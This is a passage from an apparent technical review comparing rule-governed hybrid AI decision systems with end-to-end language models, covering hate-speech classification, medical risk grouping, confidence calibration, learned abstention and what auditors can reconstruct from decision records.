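Rules can also make a capable model perform worse. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) found this for one model in a study of online hate speech. Section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code punishes a post only if it attacks someone by inciting hatred or calling for violence, the target belongs to a protected group, and the post could disturb the public peace. In the rule-governed version, a model answers a separate yes-or-no question about each element, and code combines the answers. In the end-to-end version, one long prompt contains the same legal material and describes the logic in words.

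The test used 868 posts on which two lay annotators agreed. Precision is the share of flagged posts that were punishable, and recall is the share of punishable posts that the system flagged.

| Model | Precision, rules | Recall, rules | Precision, prompt | Recall, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

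With the prompt, GPT-4o flagged almost every punishable post, but two-thirds of the posts it flagged were legal. The models tended to treat offensive posts as criminal. Many flagged Holocaust denial, for example, which a different subsection covers. Asking about each element separately largely prevented this.

The rules led GPT-5 mini to flag fewer legal posts by mistake but miss more punishable ones. A post counts as punishable only if every required element gets a "yes", so one wrong "no" is enough to miss it. A model that recognises each of three elements 90% of the time will find all three in only 73% of punishable posts. GPT-5 mini did much worse, finding about 11 of 80 punishable posts by a rough calculation from the published rates. Its accuracy still rose from 78% to 92%, because most posts are legal and it now flagged hardly any. Hölter and colleagues' system for checking medical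 bills made a similar trade-off, with fewer wrong approvals but also fewer correct outcomes overall.

The test's setup somewhat favours the rules. A legal researcher spent about eight hours building the rule tree and refining it on some 50 other posts, using GPT-4o, and a prompt might also have improved with that much work. Von Cossel is also affiliated with the company behind the method. But the rules clearly don't suit every model equally, so a team that changes the model in such a system has to measure both kinds of error again.

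### Long interviews and emergency calls

Handschuh and colleagues fixed their designs and success criteria before testing, which guards against picking favourable measures afterwards. In their simulated intake interviews, the hybrid made no mistakes, while a model that applied the same rules itself was wrong in about a third of the interviews with 64 questions and almost half of those with 96.

Longer interviews give the model more chances to make a mistake, but it also became less reliable on each question somewhere between 48 and 64 questions. A constant error rate of about 0.7% per question would explain both of the results above, but at that rate the model would have got only about 43 of the 60 48-question interviews right, and it got at least 58.

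The gap was wider for weaker models. Without step-by-step reasoning, the same model decided 10 of 30 conversations correctly by itself and all 30 when the rules governed the decisions. Handschuh and colleagues also tested six models that run on local computers, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. None met the researchers' criterion alone, but in the hybrid, a model with 9 billion parameters was enough for single decisions.

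In the telephone-triage test, the model alone did better at first, but the two were almost level after the researchers repaired the hybrid. The 280 runs used only 14 simulated callers, an average of 20 runs each, so one misjudged answer could recur many times. The hybrid's 37 errors before the repair may have come from as few as two callers, and its final lead of four runs means very little. Its near-perfect result with new callers is better evidence that the repair worked, because the researchers had not used those callers to find the fault.

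If the researchers had stopped after the first round, they would have reported that the model alone was better. Other comparisons may contain similar undetected faults in either design.

### When a hybrid is worth building

From these tests, Handschuh and colleagues derive a guide that starts by asking whether a hybrid is needed at all. They recommend one if at least one of these conditions holds:

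- People need to be able to prove or audit how the system reached each decision.
- The model can take actions itself, and a few of them are forbidden in all circumstances.
- A long process or a large rulebook is involved, which in their tests meant about 64 rules in one conversation.
- The answer is a list, count or total over many objects.
- Only a weak, local or cheap model is available.
- Somebody has to check every change to the rules before the system starts using it.

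Otherwise they prefer the simplest design that meets the need. They do not list saving money as a reason to choose the hybrid, because its cost advantage in long interviews disappears once providers discount input that a model has already processed.

The conditions about long processes, lists and weak models depend on what models can do, so they will apply to fewer systems as models improve. The threshold of 64 comes from invented interviews and mostly one family of models. In Xiao and Cai's bankruptcy test, three small current models made no mistakes in 69 cases, which suggests that the range of tasks a model can handle alone is already growing. Simpson and colleagues, whose rule engine beat models on legal questions with several conditions, say it would count against them if a model alone got at least 95% of the same 949 test cases right.

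The need for an audit trail won't fade in the same way, because a correct answer doesn't show that the model used the rule. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) tested this with five models in 20 areas of regulation by deleting the rule from the prompt, swapping it for another or reversing its meaning. Many correct verdicts stayed the same. The models responded much more when the rule alone determined the outcome, so they don't always ignore rules. But an organisation that sees only a high accuracy score can't tell which of its decisions would change if the rule changed.

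EndoGov has only twelve rules, so their number wouldn't justify a hybrid under this guide. The stronger reasons for using one are that doctors need to see which rule decided a patient's treatment, and that the guideline behind the rules has already changed.

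## What each design does to confidence scores

When a post-hoc rule wrapper overrides a model, the new label needs its own confidence score. Suppose the model put a patient at high risk with confidence 0.8, and the POLE rule changed the label to "low". The 0.8 applies to the rejected label. The probability the model gave to "low", perhaps 0.05, is also unsuitable because the model calculated it without the rule.

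Keeping the 0.8 is the easiest option but the worst, because the more strongly the model favoured the wrong label, the more certain the corrected one would appear. Setting the score to 1.0 is easier to defend, since the rule permits only one label, but it reflects only certainty about the rule's logic and ignores the chance that the mutation result is wrong.

A better repair uses the rule's measured reliability as the confidence score. If a hospital has checked 200 earlier POLE overrides and found the final label right in 192, the next override gets a score of 0.96. This score reflects errors in both the trigger detection and the rule, because either can lead to a wrong label.

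Measured reliability is misleading when a rule has few past cases. EndoGov's tumour-type rule settled only five patients in the main test. Even if all five labels were right, a score of 5/5 = 1.0 would be too high for the sixth. A standard correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

score = (right + 1) / (uses + 2) = 6 / 7 = 0.86

In *RCProb*, Obregon (2026) tested the confidence scores from a program that condenses large collections of decision trees into short rule lists. Each rule's score was the share of matching training cases it got right. Across 23 datasets, more than 70% of the rules scored exactly 1.0. Among rules that later applied to fewer than ten new cases, the scores were too high by about 0.2 on average. Obregon's replacement, which smooths the counts, reduced the excess to 0.13.

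### Adding up the evidence states

A rule-governed structure can calculate a score from the uncertainty in its evidence fields. An evidence state is one complete set of field values. The rules assign a decision to each state, so the probability of a decision is

P(decision) = Σ P(evidence state)

where the sum runs over all states that lead to the decision. DeepProbLog and similar systems use this formula.

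Suppose the molecular component gives a POLE mutation a probability of 0.9, and the slide component gives a serous tumour a probability of 0.8. Assume also that the patient's other findings would put her at low risk if she had neither. There are four evidence states:

| POLE | Tumour type | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutated | Serous | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | Low |
| Mutated | Other | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | Low |
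| Not mutated | Serous | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | High |
| Not mutated | Other | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | Low |

The probability of "low" is 0.72 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.92. This is slightly higher than the confidence in the mutation, because the answer would still be "low" if the POLE result were false and the tumour were not serous.

Confidence falls quickly when a decision needs many facts at once. Suppose a benefit has five conditions, the system reads all five as met, and each reading is right with probability 0.95. If the errors are independent, all five readings are right with probability

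0.95⁵ = 0.77

Almost one approval in four would therefore be wrong, although every field looks reliable. A refusal is much less likely to be wrong, because that happens only if the applicant really meets all five conditions. If the system reads one condition as unmet and four as met, the probability of this is 0.05 × 0.95⁴ = 0.04. If it reads two as unmet, the probability is 0.002. The same extractor thus supports a confidence of 0.77 for an approval and 0.96 or more for a refusal.

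*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which many misreadings did not affect the final label. The system identified symptoms on chest X-rays, and the label was the number of symptoms present. It got every symptom right in 47% of cases but the label right in 72%. In the 25% of cases where only the label was right, errors cancelled out, for instance when the system missed one symptom and wrongly reported another.

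How much an error in a field's probability affects the answer depends on the rules. *DeepSWIP* (2026) shows that, for what-if questions in probabilistic logic programs, the main part of the error in an answer is the error in the field's probability multiplied by the answer's sensitivity to that field. In the table above, the sensitivity to POLE is 0.8. If the true probability of a mutation were 0.8 instead of 0.9, the probability of "low" would fall by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, to 0.84.

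### Errors with a common cause

Multiplying probabilities is valid only if the errors are independent. In the benefits example, one badly scanned letter might spoil all five readings. All five would be right 95% of the time if the errors always coincided, and 75% of the time if they never did. Assuming independence gives 77%, which is close to the worst case, so the assumption is fairly cautious for approvals.

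Assuming that errors are independent can greatly understate the risk of a wrong refusal. Suppose the two unmet conditions are read from the same letter, and misreading it makes both readings wrong. The second reading then doesn't confirm the first, and the chance of refusing an applicant who qualifies is about 4%, not the 0.2% that independence would imply.

The independence assumption can also hide a systematic misreading. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell whether two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, were different. The networks got feedback only on the final answer. All 20 runs learned the task, but in 11 the network read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, with high confidence. Misreading both digits this way doesn't change whether they differ, so the feedback couldn't reveal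 the mistake.

A well-calibrated network would split its probability equally between "0 and 1" and "1 and 0". A network that scores each digit independently can't do this. If it gave each digit a 50% chance of being a 1, it would also put half the probability on the two digits being the same, and its answers would become guesses. When van Krieken and colleagues let a network score the four combinations jointly and adjusted the training, it learned the correct split.

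Designers don't have to assume that facts are independent. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) calls this assumption a modelling choice and notes that rules can link facts through a shared cause. In the benefits example, an engineer could add "letter misread" as a fact on which both readings depend. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) instead trains a network to model the dependence between facts. Both approaches need data on which errors occur together, and an organisation that has tested its fields only one at a time won't have that data.

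Another option is to replace the single score with a list of possible answers. Bortolotti and colleagues' method, CoCoCo, uses checked cases to build one list of labels and one of evidence states, each designed to contain the truth 90% of the time. It then deletes every label that no listed evidence supports and every evidence state that leads to no listed label. On the chest X-rays, the final lists averaged 1.6 labels and 2.9 evidence states, and contained the truth in 88% and 83% of cases respectively. Deletion can remove a correct entry, so the guarantee for each list falls from 90% to 80%. The guarantee also holds only on average over all patients, so the lists could miss the truth more often for a rare group. Still, a doctor can act on a list more easily than on a score of 0.77, because a list containing both "low" and "high" shows that the patient needs further review.

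### EndoGov's calibration

The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) that Dai and colleagues report for their main test. Lower values are better.

| System | Correct risk group | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 46.0% | 0.436 |
| GPT-4o with rules (wrapper) | 52.9% | 0.388 |
| Guideline table alone | 80.0% | 0.200 |
| TransMME (fusion model) | 90.4% | 0.121 |
| EndoGov with Llama-3.3-70B | 88.2% | 0.090 |
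| EndoGov with Qwen2.5-72B | 79.1% | 0.081 |
| EndoGov with GPT-4o | 94.3% | 0.075 |
| Rules with logistic regression | 88.4% | 0.042 |

The wrapper improved GPT-4o's calibration only by correcting labels, and the confidence scores remained far too high. If a system is overconfident throughout, its expected calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, GPT-4o's average confidence was about 0.90 without the rules and 0.92 with them. A wrapper around a better-calibrated model would presumably do better, but Dai and colleagues did not test one.

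The simplest hybrid that can handle open cases, which uses logistic regression, has the best calibration. This makes sense because its training directly rewards accurate probabilities, whereas a language model that writes "0.9" has no such constraint. However, it classified about 32 fewer patients correctly than EndoGov. A hospital that acts on every label should therefore prefer EndoGov, but one that uses the scores to choose patients for review has a reason to consider the regression hybrid.

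EndoGov's ECE also shows why a low value is a poor goal by itself. A system that gives every decision a confidence of 1.0 has an ECE equal to its error rate, as the guideline table does here (0.200 and 20.0%). EndoGov's error rate was 5.7%, so assigning 1.0 to every patient would have lowered its ECE from 0.075 to 0.057 but removed any warning the scores contain. Since its actual ECE is higher than its error rate, some of its scores must have been too low. The same is true of TransMME.

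The order of the top two systems is uncertain. When Dai and colleagues tested different guideline-search settings, EndoGov's ECE stayed between 0.028 and 0.032, lower than in the main result. If these figures are right, EndoGov is better calibrated than the regression version. They don't explain the difference, and the accuracy figures from this test also disagree with the main result.

### Certainty on the hard path

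EndoGov's algorithm sets the confidence to 1.0 whenever a mandatory rule decides a case, which the evidence doesn't justify. In the audit of POLE and p53 triggers, 209 triggers fired, of which 201 (96.2%) were real and 8 were false.

The final labels may be somewhat more reliable than the triggers, because a false trigger can still lead to the right risk group. EndoGov's totals imply about 9 errors among the 279 hard-path patients, or a reliability of 0.97. A score of 1.0 instead of 0.97 would place all of these patients, including the roughly nine with wrong labels, among the most certain cases, and no review threshold could select them.

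A single score of 0.97 for the whole hard path would still be too crude. In Dai and colleagues' wider count, the RNA method reported a decisive molecular finding in 12 patients, and all 12 findings were false. Eight were for abnormal p53 and one for POLE, so these nine patients would have matched a mandatory rule and received a confidence of 1.0.

The hard path overwrites the molecular component's lower scores for RNA results, so they don't help here. A better design would measure reliability separately for each combination of rule and evidence source, so that "abnormal p53 from DNA" and "abnormal p53 from RNA" get different scores.

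### Temperature scaling

Engineers often correct overconfident scores with *temperature scaling*. A model first calculates a total for each label and then converts the totals into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every total by the same number T before the conversion:

P(label k) = exp(total for k / T) / Σ exp(total for each label / T)

Engineers choose T using cases held out from training. A value above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and a value below 1 moves them apart. If two labels have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the odds are 9 to 1. Setting T to 2 takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, or probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The order of the labels stays the same, so the decision doesn't change.

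On EndoGov's soft path, temperature scaling reduced the ECE by 80% without affecting accuracy. It can't help on the hard path, because dividing by the temperature changes nothing when one label has a probability of 1 and the rest have 0.

Better calibration may not help anyone find the errors. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) studied more than 23,000 answers to mathematics problems from a language model. The model's confidence averaged 0.79, but its accuracy was 0.52. A related method, which can adjust the scores more flexibly but keeps them in order, brought confidence closer to accuracy and lowered the ECE from 0.278 to 0.008. The scores were still no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, since the chance that a correct answer had a higher score than a wrong one stayed at 72%.

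A single temperature can also be wrong for part of the data. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) found that one model was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with 11 or more options and underconfident by 0.12 on one kind of two-way question. A single value of T would have moved confidence in the wrong direction for one of these groups, so the recipe fits a separate value for each. In a hybrid, the natural groups are the decision path and the evidence source.

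*MedBayes-Lite* (2025) warns that the correction may stop working when the cases change. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested decision models on sentence pairs designed to exploit superficial reading. Calibration error rose to about 0.18 for the two smallest models but stayed below 0.09 for all the larger ones. A hospital that changes its laboratory or slide scanner should therefore measure calibration again.

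### Referral by evidence source

A system *abstains* when it refers a case to a person or a further check instead of deciding it. It usually refers every case whose confidence score falls below a threshold. Dai and colleagues found this uninformative for EndoGov because the scores were overconfident. In their referral simulation, the scores also took only two values, 1.0 and 0.75, and a threshold can't separate patients who share a score.

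Referral by evidence source worked better. A simulated policy released a decision only if it rested on a direct DNA result and referred all other patients. It released 66.9% of the decisions, covering about 362 patients, and 98.6% of these were correct (five errors). It referred the other 179 patients, of whom EndoGov had misclassified about 26, so doctors would review about seven patients for each error they could catch.

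This policy needs no score, and anyone can check whether a DNA result exists. But its success may partly reflect which patients had DNA results, since only 12 of those patients lacked a decisive molecular finding. If a hospital tested everybody's DNA, the policy would release every decision, and the 98.6% accuracy might not hold.

On the 95 patients from the separate CPTAC collection, Dai and colleagues simulated a stricter policy that released only hard-path decisions with a score of 1.0. All 17 released decisions were correct, though a sample that small is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 16%. The policy referred all 15 patients whom EndoGov had misclassified and 63 whom it had classified correctly, so doctors would have to review 82% of the cases. Neither simulation measured whether doctors would correct the errors in the cases they received.

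### Rules that carry probabilities

A mandatory rule such as the POLE rule has a fixed outcome, so the uncertainty lies in the evidence. Many useful rules are only tendencies, so the rules themselves need probabilities. *LLM-AR* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses founders' traits to predict which startups will succeed. A language model writes the rules, and ProbLog, a probabilistic logic language, applies them.

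In their small example program, a founder has a strong education with probability 0.7 and strong work experience with probability 0.2. A rule gives success a probability of 0.6 if both are present. The program returns

0.7 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.084

The language model, DeepSeek-V3, first proposes rules with probabilities, based on founders with known outcomes. A program then finds the training founders who match each rule, counts how many succeeded, and marks rules with too few matches. The model uses these figures to revise its rules, and the process repeats with new founders.

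The test set had 6,000 founders, 10% of them successful. The system was right in 59.5% of its picks but found only 8.7% of the successful founders. Among 1,000 founders with 100 successes, it would pick about 15 and be right about 9 of them. GPT-4o mini, the best language model working alone, was right in 49.5% of its picks and found 8.0% of the successes. When GPT-4o mini applied the finished rules in place of ProbLog, it was right in 46.2% of its picks and found 12.0% of the successes.

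The rules are readable, and investors can change the thresholds to trade missed successes against bad picks, but the final numbers are not reliable probabilities. The researchers rescaled the rule probabilities to spread them out before running ProbLog, and they report no calibration error. ProbLog also treats separate rules as independent. One of the system's policies assigns a 0.40 probability of success to founders with past acquisitions and career growth, and 0.32 to those with perseverance and vision. A founder who matches both rules would get 1 − 0.60 × 0.68 = 0.59, even if the two rules mostly describe the same people.

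Successes are also overrepresented in the data. Only about 1.9% of real startups at this stage succeed on this scale. If the system selected the same fractions of successful and unsuccessful founders from that population, only about 20% of its picks would be right. Every probability attached to a rule would need a similar correction, as would the probability attached to a medical rule that moved from a specialist clinic to general screening.

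### Learning when to abstain

An end-to-end model can also learn abstention as one of its answers. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) presents EvaluatorDPT, a small text classifier that answers "yes", "no" or "TBD" (to be determined). Its training data include examples in which the evidence doesn't settle the question. For instance, evidence that a manager approved one new project doesn't show that the manager approved all of them.

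The model was right on 82.6% of 44,597 test cases. Its ECE was low, at 0.034 on the validation data and 0.041 on the test data. Yet it gave a firm answer in 2,872 of the 14,064 cases where the correct answer was "TBD", or about one in five. In 1,729 of these it answered "yes", with an average confidence of 0.74. A business that automatically acted on every "yes" would have acted on those 1,729 cases without sufficient evidence.

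These results include a final round of training on 323 difficult examples, which left overall performance unchanged but lowered the rate of errors at a confidence of 0.85 or more from 5.6% to 4.9%. The system can also apply a threshold to the learned answer. When it withheld the least certain 10% of cases, the average F1 on the rest rose from 0.825 to 0.863.

The study doesn't establish that learning to abstain works better than a threshold alone. Its baseline was the same model with the "TBD" answer removed, which guaranteed a score of zero on a third of the task. Chandrasekaran acknowledges that a fair test would need separately trained models with thresholds. The data come mostly from public collections of sentence pairs, and the model accepts at most 128 tokens (short pieces of text), so the results may not apply to medical files or benefit claims.

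Even when a "TBD" is reliable, the reviewer still has to examine the whole case, because the answer doesn't identify the missing fact. A rule-governed structure could instead use the same three answers for each evidence field. A "TBD" in the POLE field would then show which test is missing, and the system would request it only if the result could change the label.

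## What an auditor can reconstruct

When someone disputes a decision months later, an auditor has to work out how the system reached it from whatever the organisation stored at the time. For patient TCGA-AP-A051, whose POLE mutation put her in the low-risk group despite an aggressive-looking tumour, the auditor would need to ask:

1. What evidence did the system use?
2. Where did that evidence come from, for example a DNA test or an estimate from RNA?
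3. Which version of which rule applied?
4. What did the rule override?
5. What alternatives did the system have?
6. Can someone replay the decision and get the same result?

The table shows how fully an auditor can answer questions under each design. It includes two wrappers, one that stores only its final label and one that stores everything available to it. It assumes the other designs also store what they can.

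| Question | End-to-end model | Wrapper, label only | Wrapper, full logging | Rule-governed structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence used | Whole input, but not which parts mattered | Unknown | Fields if a rule decided, otherwise as for the model | Fields |
| Source of evidence | Source of the input files | Unknown | Source of each field | Source of each field |
| Rule version | Model version only | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
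| Override | None to record | Unknown | The model's label and the rule that replaced it | Matching rules with lower priority |
| Alternatives | Probabilities of other labels | Unknown | Those probabilities and other matching rules | Other matching rules |
| Replay | If the same model is still available | No | Rules always, model if still available | Rules always, extraction if its models are still available |

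When a mandatory rule decides a case, the last two columns are nearly the same, so better logging helps an auditor more than changing the design would. The columns differ when no mandatory rule applies. With the wrapper, the auditor can see the input and the score but no reason for the decision. The auditor of a rule-governed structure can trace the decision to a row of a guideline table, unless the structure passed the case to a language model.

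Replaying a decision can mean rerunning the whole system from the slide and the laboratory data, or only recalculating the label from the stored fields. An auditor could do the recalculation by hand on EndoGov's hard path, but the soft path may require GPT-4o, which its provider could change or withdraw. Dai and colleagues' list of what an EndoGov record contains includes neither a rule version nor a model version. The source clause would show which guideline the rule came from, but not whether an engineer had since changed the rule.

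No record helps if other code alters an answer before the system stores it, as in a Silent Rule Override.

### Decision records and admission logs

In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) tested how much a full decision record adds to an ordinary log. Brain API is a prototype that chooses how to carry out a request under written policies. For example, if a compliance officer asks for a report on a dataset, it is meant to list the services that could write one, remove those that break a policy, rank the rest and select the best. It stores the candidates, the reason for each rejection and the ranking.

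The comparison was with admission control, in which a checker receives one proposal, accepts or rejects it, and logs the result. Chernov took the test material from Gatekeeper, a public library of policies for Kubernetes, which is software for running programs across many servers. Ten of the policies came with both a permitted and a forbidden sample configuration. Chernov then asked which of six questions an auditor could answer from the stored record alone:

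| Question | Decision record | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it use? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was a permitted alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can someone re-derive the decision? | Yes | No |

The decision record was sufficient for all six questions and the admission log for two. Chernov also re-derived all 10 decisions from their records.

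Chernov chose the questions, however, and several concern alternatives, which an admission controller never receives. The score of 6 to 2 therefore mostly reflects the two systems' different functions. The questions also don't cover where the evidence came from or which rule version applied. Both matter for a medical or benefits decision, and Brain API would do less well on them. Chernov's specification calls for a record with seven parts. The prototype stored three in full and three in part, and it omitted the decision's context. It recorded policy versions only in the text explaining a violation, so it apparently didn't record the version of a policy that rejected nothing.

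Re-deriving a decision also doesn't test whether the system applied the policies correctly. Each record lists which options passed the policies and how they ranked, and the check uses those recorded results to test whether the system chose the highest-ranked option that passed. An early version of the prototype got 5 of 42 policy cases wrong, all involving exemptions, which Chernov discovered by comparing its verdicts with those published in the library. A decision based on one of those errors could still have passed the re-derivation check. To detect such errors, an auditor has to apply the rule again, using its text and the original evidence.

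A full record is also useful when a system can't decide. In one of Chernov's examples, one policy requires European personal data to stay in European data centres, while another requires sensitive financial data to go to a highly trusted service that exists only in the United States. No service is permitted for a dataset that contains both kinds of data. A record of which policy removed which service would show an operator this conflict, which a bare error message would not.

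### What a system records without extra work

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares four architectures by which of six kinds of evidence they produce: a decision's context, logic, thresholds, quality signals, overrides, and timing. The score is the share of these that an architecture supplies without additional logging or analysis. The last column shows an alternative score that gives half a point for evidence that extra work could recover.

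| Architecture | Score | Score with half points |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Learned model with rules | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Learned model with a human reviewer | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Several AI agents that delegate to each other | 0.00 | 0.17 |

These ratings are Solozobov's judgements, not measurements of working systems. They can't be used to choose between a wrapper and a rule-governed structure, because both combine a learned model with rules. They do show why adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself make a model easier to audit. A rule that sends a case for review can record the threshold the case crossed, whereas a reviewer may overrule a model without giving a structured reason.

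Evidence can get a high rating even if people can't understand it. Solozobov gives a learned model full credit for recording its logic, because an organisation can store the trained weights and run them again. This repeats the decision, but nobody can tell from the weights why the model made it.

The score of zero applies to systems in which agents split up a task, delegate parts of it and combine the results. Solozobov argues that some of the evidence in such systems can't be recovered, even with better logs, because the decision doesn't happen at any single point. EndoGov also calls its components agents, but they have fixed roles and report to one rule layer, so this criticism mostly doesn't apply to it.

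Combining a model with rules can split up the records an auditor needs. In Solozobov's example, a fraud model gives a payment a score of 0.72, and the payment goes through because the rules require a review only for scores of 0.75 or higher. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, an auditor needs the score, the threshold in force that day and the reason for setting it there. But the model and the rules often belong to different departments, which keep logs in different formats and delete them at different times. Using the same number for each decision in both logs, and keeping the logs for the same period, would prevent much of this trouble in both wrappers and rule-governed structures.

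### A trace is not an explanation

A rule trace lists the steps that produced a decision. An explanation generated afterwards, usually by a language model or a statistical tool, may not match how the decision was made. If EndoGov's trace shows that the POLE rule determined the label, the program ran that rule. An end-to-end language model asked to explain its output of "low" may cite the POLE mutation because it is a good reason for that label, whether or not the mutation influenced the output.

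*An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner* (2023) presents a way to check such explanations. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on 100,000 loans from the American lender Lending Club, and designed it so that they could convert its inner layers into readable rules. They then compared these rules with the reasons that a standard explanation tool gave, and found that the tool was not always right. The readable network was nearly as accurate as the best opaque model they tested, at 86.5% compared with 87.1%.

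EndoGov's records mix the two kinds of account. The matched rule on the hard path is a trace, but the record on the soft path may include a reasoning chain written by the language model, which may not describe what led to the label. The two should have different names in the record so that a doctor doesn't give them the same weight.

An explanation can also be legally inadequate. CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme, must send applicants a notice with the legal basis for a decision. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents a system that checks these notices. A language model helps turn the programme's regulations into constraints, and the system converts the notice's claims and the facts of the case into the same form. An SMT solver then checks for contradictions and identifies the provisions involved.

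Using 50 cases from published appeal decisions, the researchers report that the system found legal violations in notices that looked reasonable to a human reader. A notice that fails the check doesn't justify the decision, but the decision may still be correct, for instance if the applicant's income was too high and the notice cited her residence instead. A notice can also pass even though the agency decided for a different reason, so an auditor needs to check it against the trace as well as the law.

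A rule-governed structure can avoid much of this problem by filling in the notice with the rule, legal clause and evidence fields from the trace. The stated reason will then be the one the program used, if the template words it correctly.

### Where the trace stops

A rule trace starts from the evidence fields and doesn't show why a model filled them in as it did. EndoGov can record that a slide image came closest to the serous category and how close it was, but not which tissue features brought it close. For a letter, a quotation shows the passage that a language model relied on, but not why the model interpreted it that way.

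A wrong field can look ordinary. In another of Solozobov's fraud examples, a payment should have a risk score of 0.85, but the system calculates 0.62 from out-of-date account data. The record correctly shows the data the system had, the score of 0.62 and the rule that let the payment through, so it looks just like the record of a harmless payment. Wrongly blocked customers often complain, which prompts someone to check the record, but an unnoticed fraud leads to no complaint.

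Similarly, in EndoGov's external test, the system missed abnormal p53 in 15 patients, and an auditor would not have found it by reading their records.

Auditors can find such errors only by comparing the fields with outside evidence, and they have to include decisions that nobody has questioned. Suppose that 2% of the patients without a recorded trigger really have one. If a hospital repeats the tests for a random sample of 150 of these patients, the probability of finding at least one missed trigger is

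1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ = 0.95

A sample drawn only from complaints or low-confidence cases might contain none.

### Auditing 113 rules instead of 21,574 kidneys

When a few rules decide thousands of cases, experts can examine the rules instead of every case. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, tried this in October on the allocation of donated kidneys in the United States. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors there in 2023 never reached a patient. The organisations that handle them offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order, but may depart from the order if they expect the kidney to deteriorate before anyone accepts it. This can save the kidney, but it passes over people with a higher priority.

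The researchers trained models on past offers to estimate the probability p that a kidney would be accepted within the first 100. They set the cost of keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order at 1, and the cost of needlessly departing from the order at 0.5. The expected costs of the two choices are then

keep the order: 1 − p

depart from the order: 0.5 × p

These are equal when p is 2/3, so the system recommends departing from the order when p is lower. It uses two sets of readable rules, one from a decision tree and one extracted from a larger collection of trees. A rule can support a recommendation only if its entire 99% confidence interval lies on one side of 2/3. If neither set yields a recommendation, or the two contradict each other, the case should go to a person.

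The rules reached a decision on 20,181 of the 21,574 kidneys in the test. For the other 1,393, the researchers used a more complex model in place of a human reviewer. The combined system predicted the historical outcome correctly for 80.2% of kidneys, compared with 81.5% for the complex model alone.

All the settled cases depended on 113 rules. If an expert needed half an hour for each rule, the audit would take about 57 hours, while reviewing 21,574 kidneys at five minutes each would take almost 1,800 hours. An end-to-end model has no list of rules to review.

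A language model stood in for the clinicians in this trial. An OpenAI agent based on GPT-6 selected 20 sources, 18 of them research papers, devised its own criteria and compared the rules with the literature. Its verdicts were:

- keep 62 rules
- refer 43 rules to physicians
- consider the opposite recommendation for 8 rules

The 51 rules that the agent questioned affected only 2,710 kidneys, about 13% of those that the rules had settled. They affected 32% of the kidneys for which only one set of rules had produced a recommendation, compared with 10% of those on which both sets agreed. Clinicians with little time could start with the rules behind the first group.

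The eight proposed reversals need more caution. Six concern donors with sudden kidney damage, but the agent did not discover this pattern independently, because the researchers had told it to prioritize such rules. One rule covers kidneys with a good overall quality score from donors who had very high creatinine, a sign of kidney damage, and whose recorded cause of death was not lack of oxygen. Its confidence interval for early acceptance was 16% to 53%, so the system recommended departing from the normal order. The agent proposed keeping the order because recent studies suggest that such kidneys need not do worse after a transplant.

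That argument seems to rest on a confusion between two questions. The rule predicts whether a hospital will accept a kidney quickly, and the studies are about how well the kidney works after transplant. If hospitals keep turning down these kidneys, offering them in the normal order could waste organs that would have worked well. The studies give hospitals a good reason to reconsider what they refuse, as Pollack and colleagues also suggest, but they don't show that the prediction is wrong. A transplant specialist might have noticed this, and the researchers call for a fuller clinical review.

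Auditing by rule also can't reveal a mistyped creatinine value. An auditor could combine the two approaches by reviewing each rule and then checking the source documents for a random sample of the cases it decided.

### What three oncologists thought

There is very little evidence on whether decision records help people judge a system's decisions. The three oncologists who reviewed 20 cases for Dai and colleagues trusted EndoGov's overrides and, in a short questionnaire, rated the clarity of its soft-path records 4.0 out of 5 on average. They gave 4.3 out of 5 to using the records as summaries before meetings where specialists discuss a patient. They wanted the record to show more prominently which row of the guideline table the system had applied, but their main concern was that cases based on RNA needed a clearer flag for mandatory review.

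Two of the oncologists work at a hospital that also employs some of the paper's authors, and the third works at an affiliated hospital. None of them saw the output of another design, so their scores can't show that EndoGov's records are more useful than a well-kept wrapper log. The questionnaire also included a question about whether the final risk groups were correct, but the paper gives no score for it.

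Doctors could also find a record clear and trustworthy without noticing its mistakes. A better experiment would be to insert errors into some of the records, such as a wrong p53 result or a misquoted clause, and count how many the doctors noticed with and without the full record. A tidy record with a citation might even make some errors harder to notice. Dai and colleagues plan a larger study of decision time and agreement between doctors.

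### What the law requires

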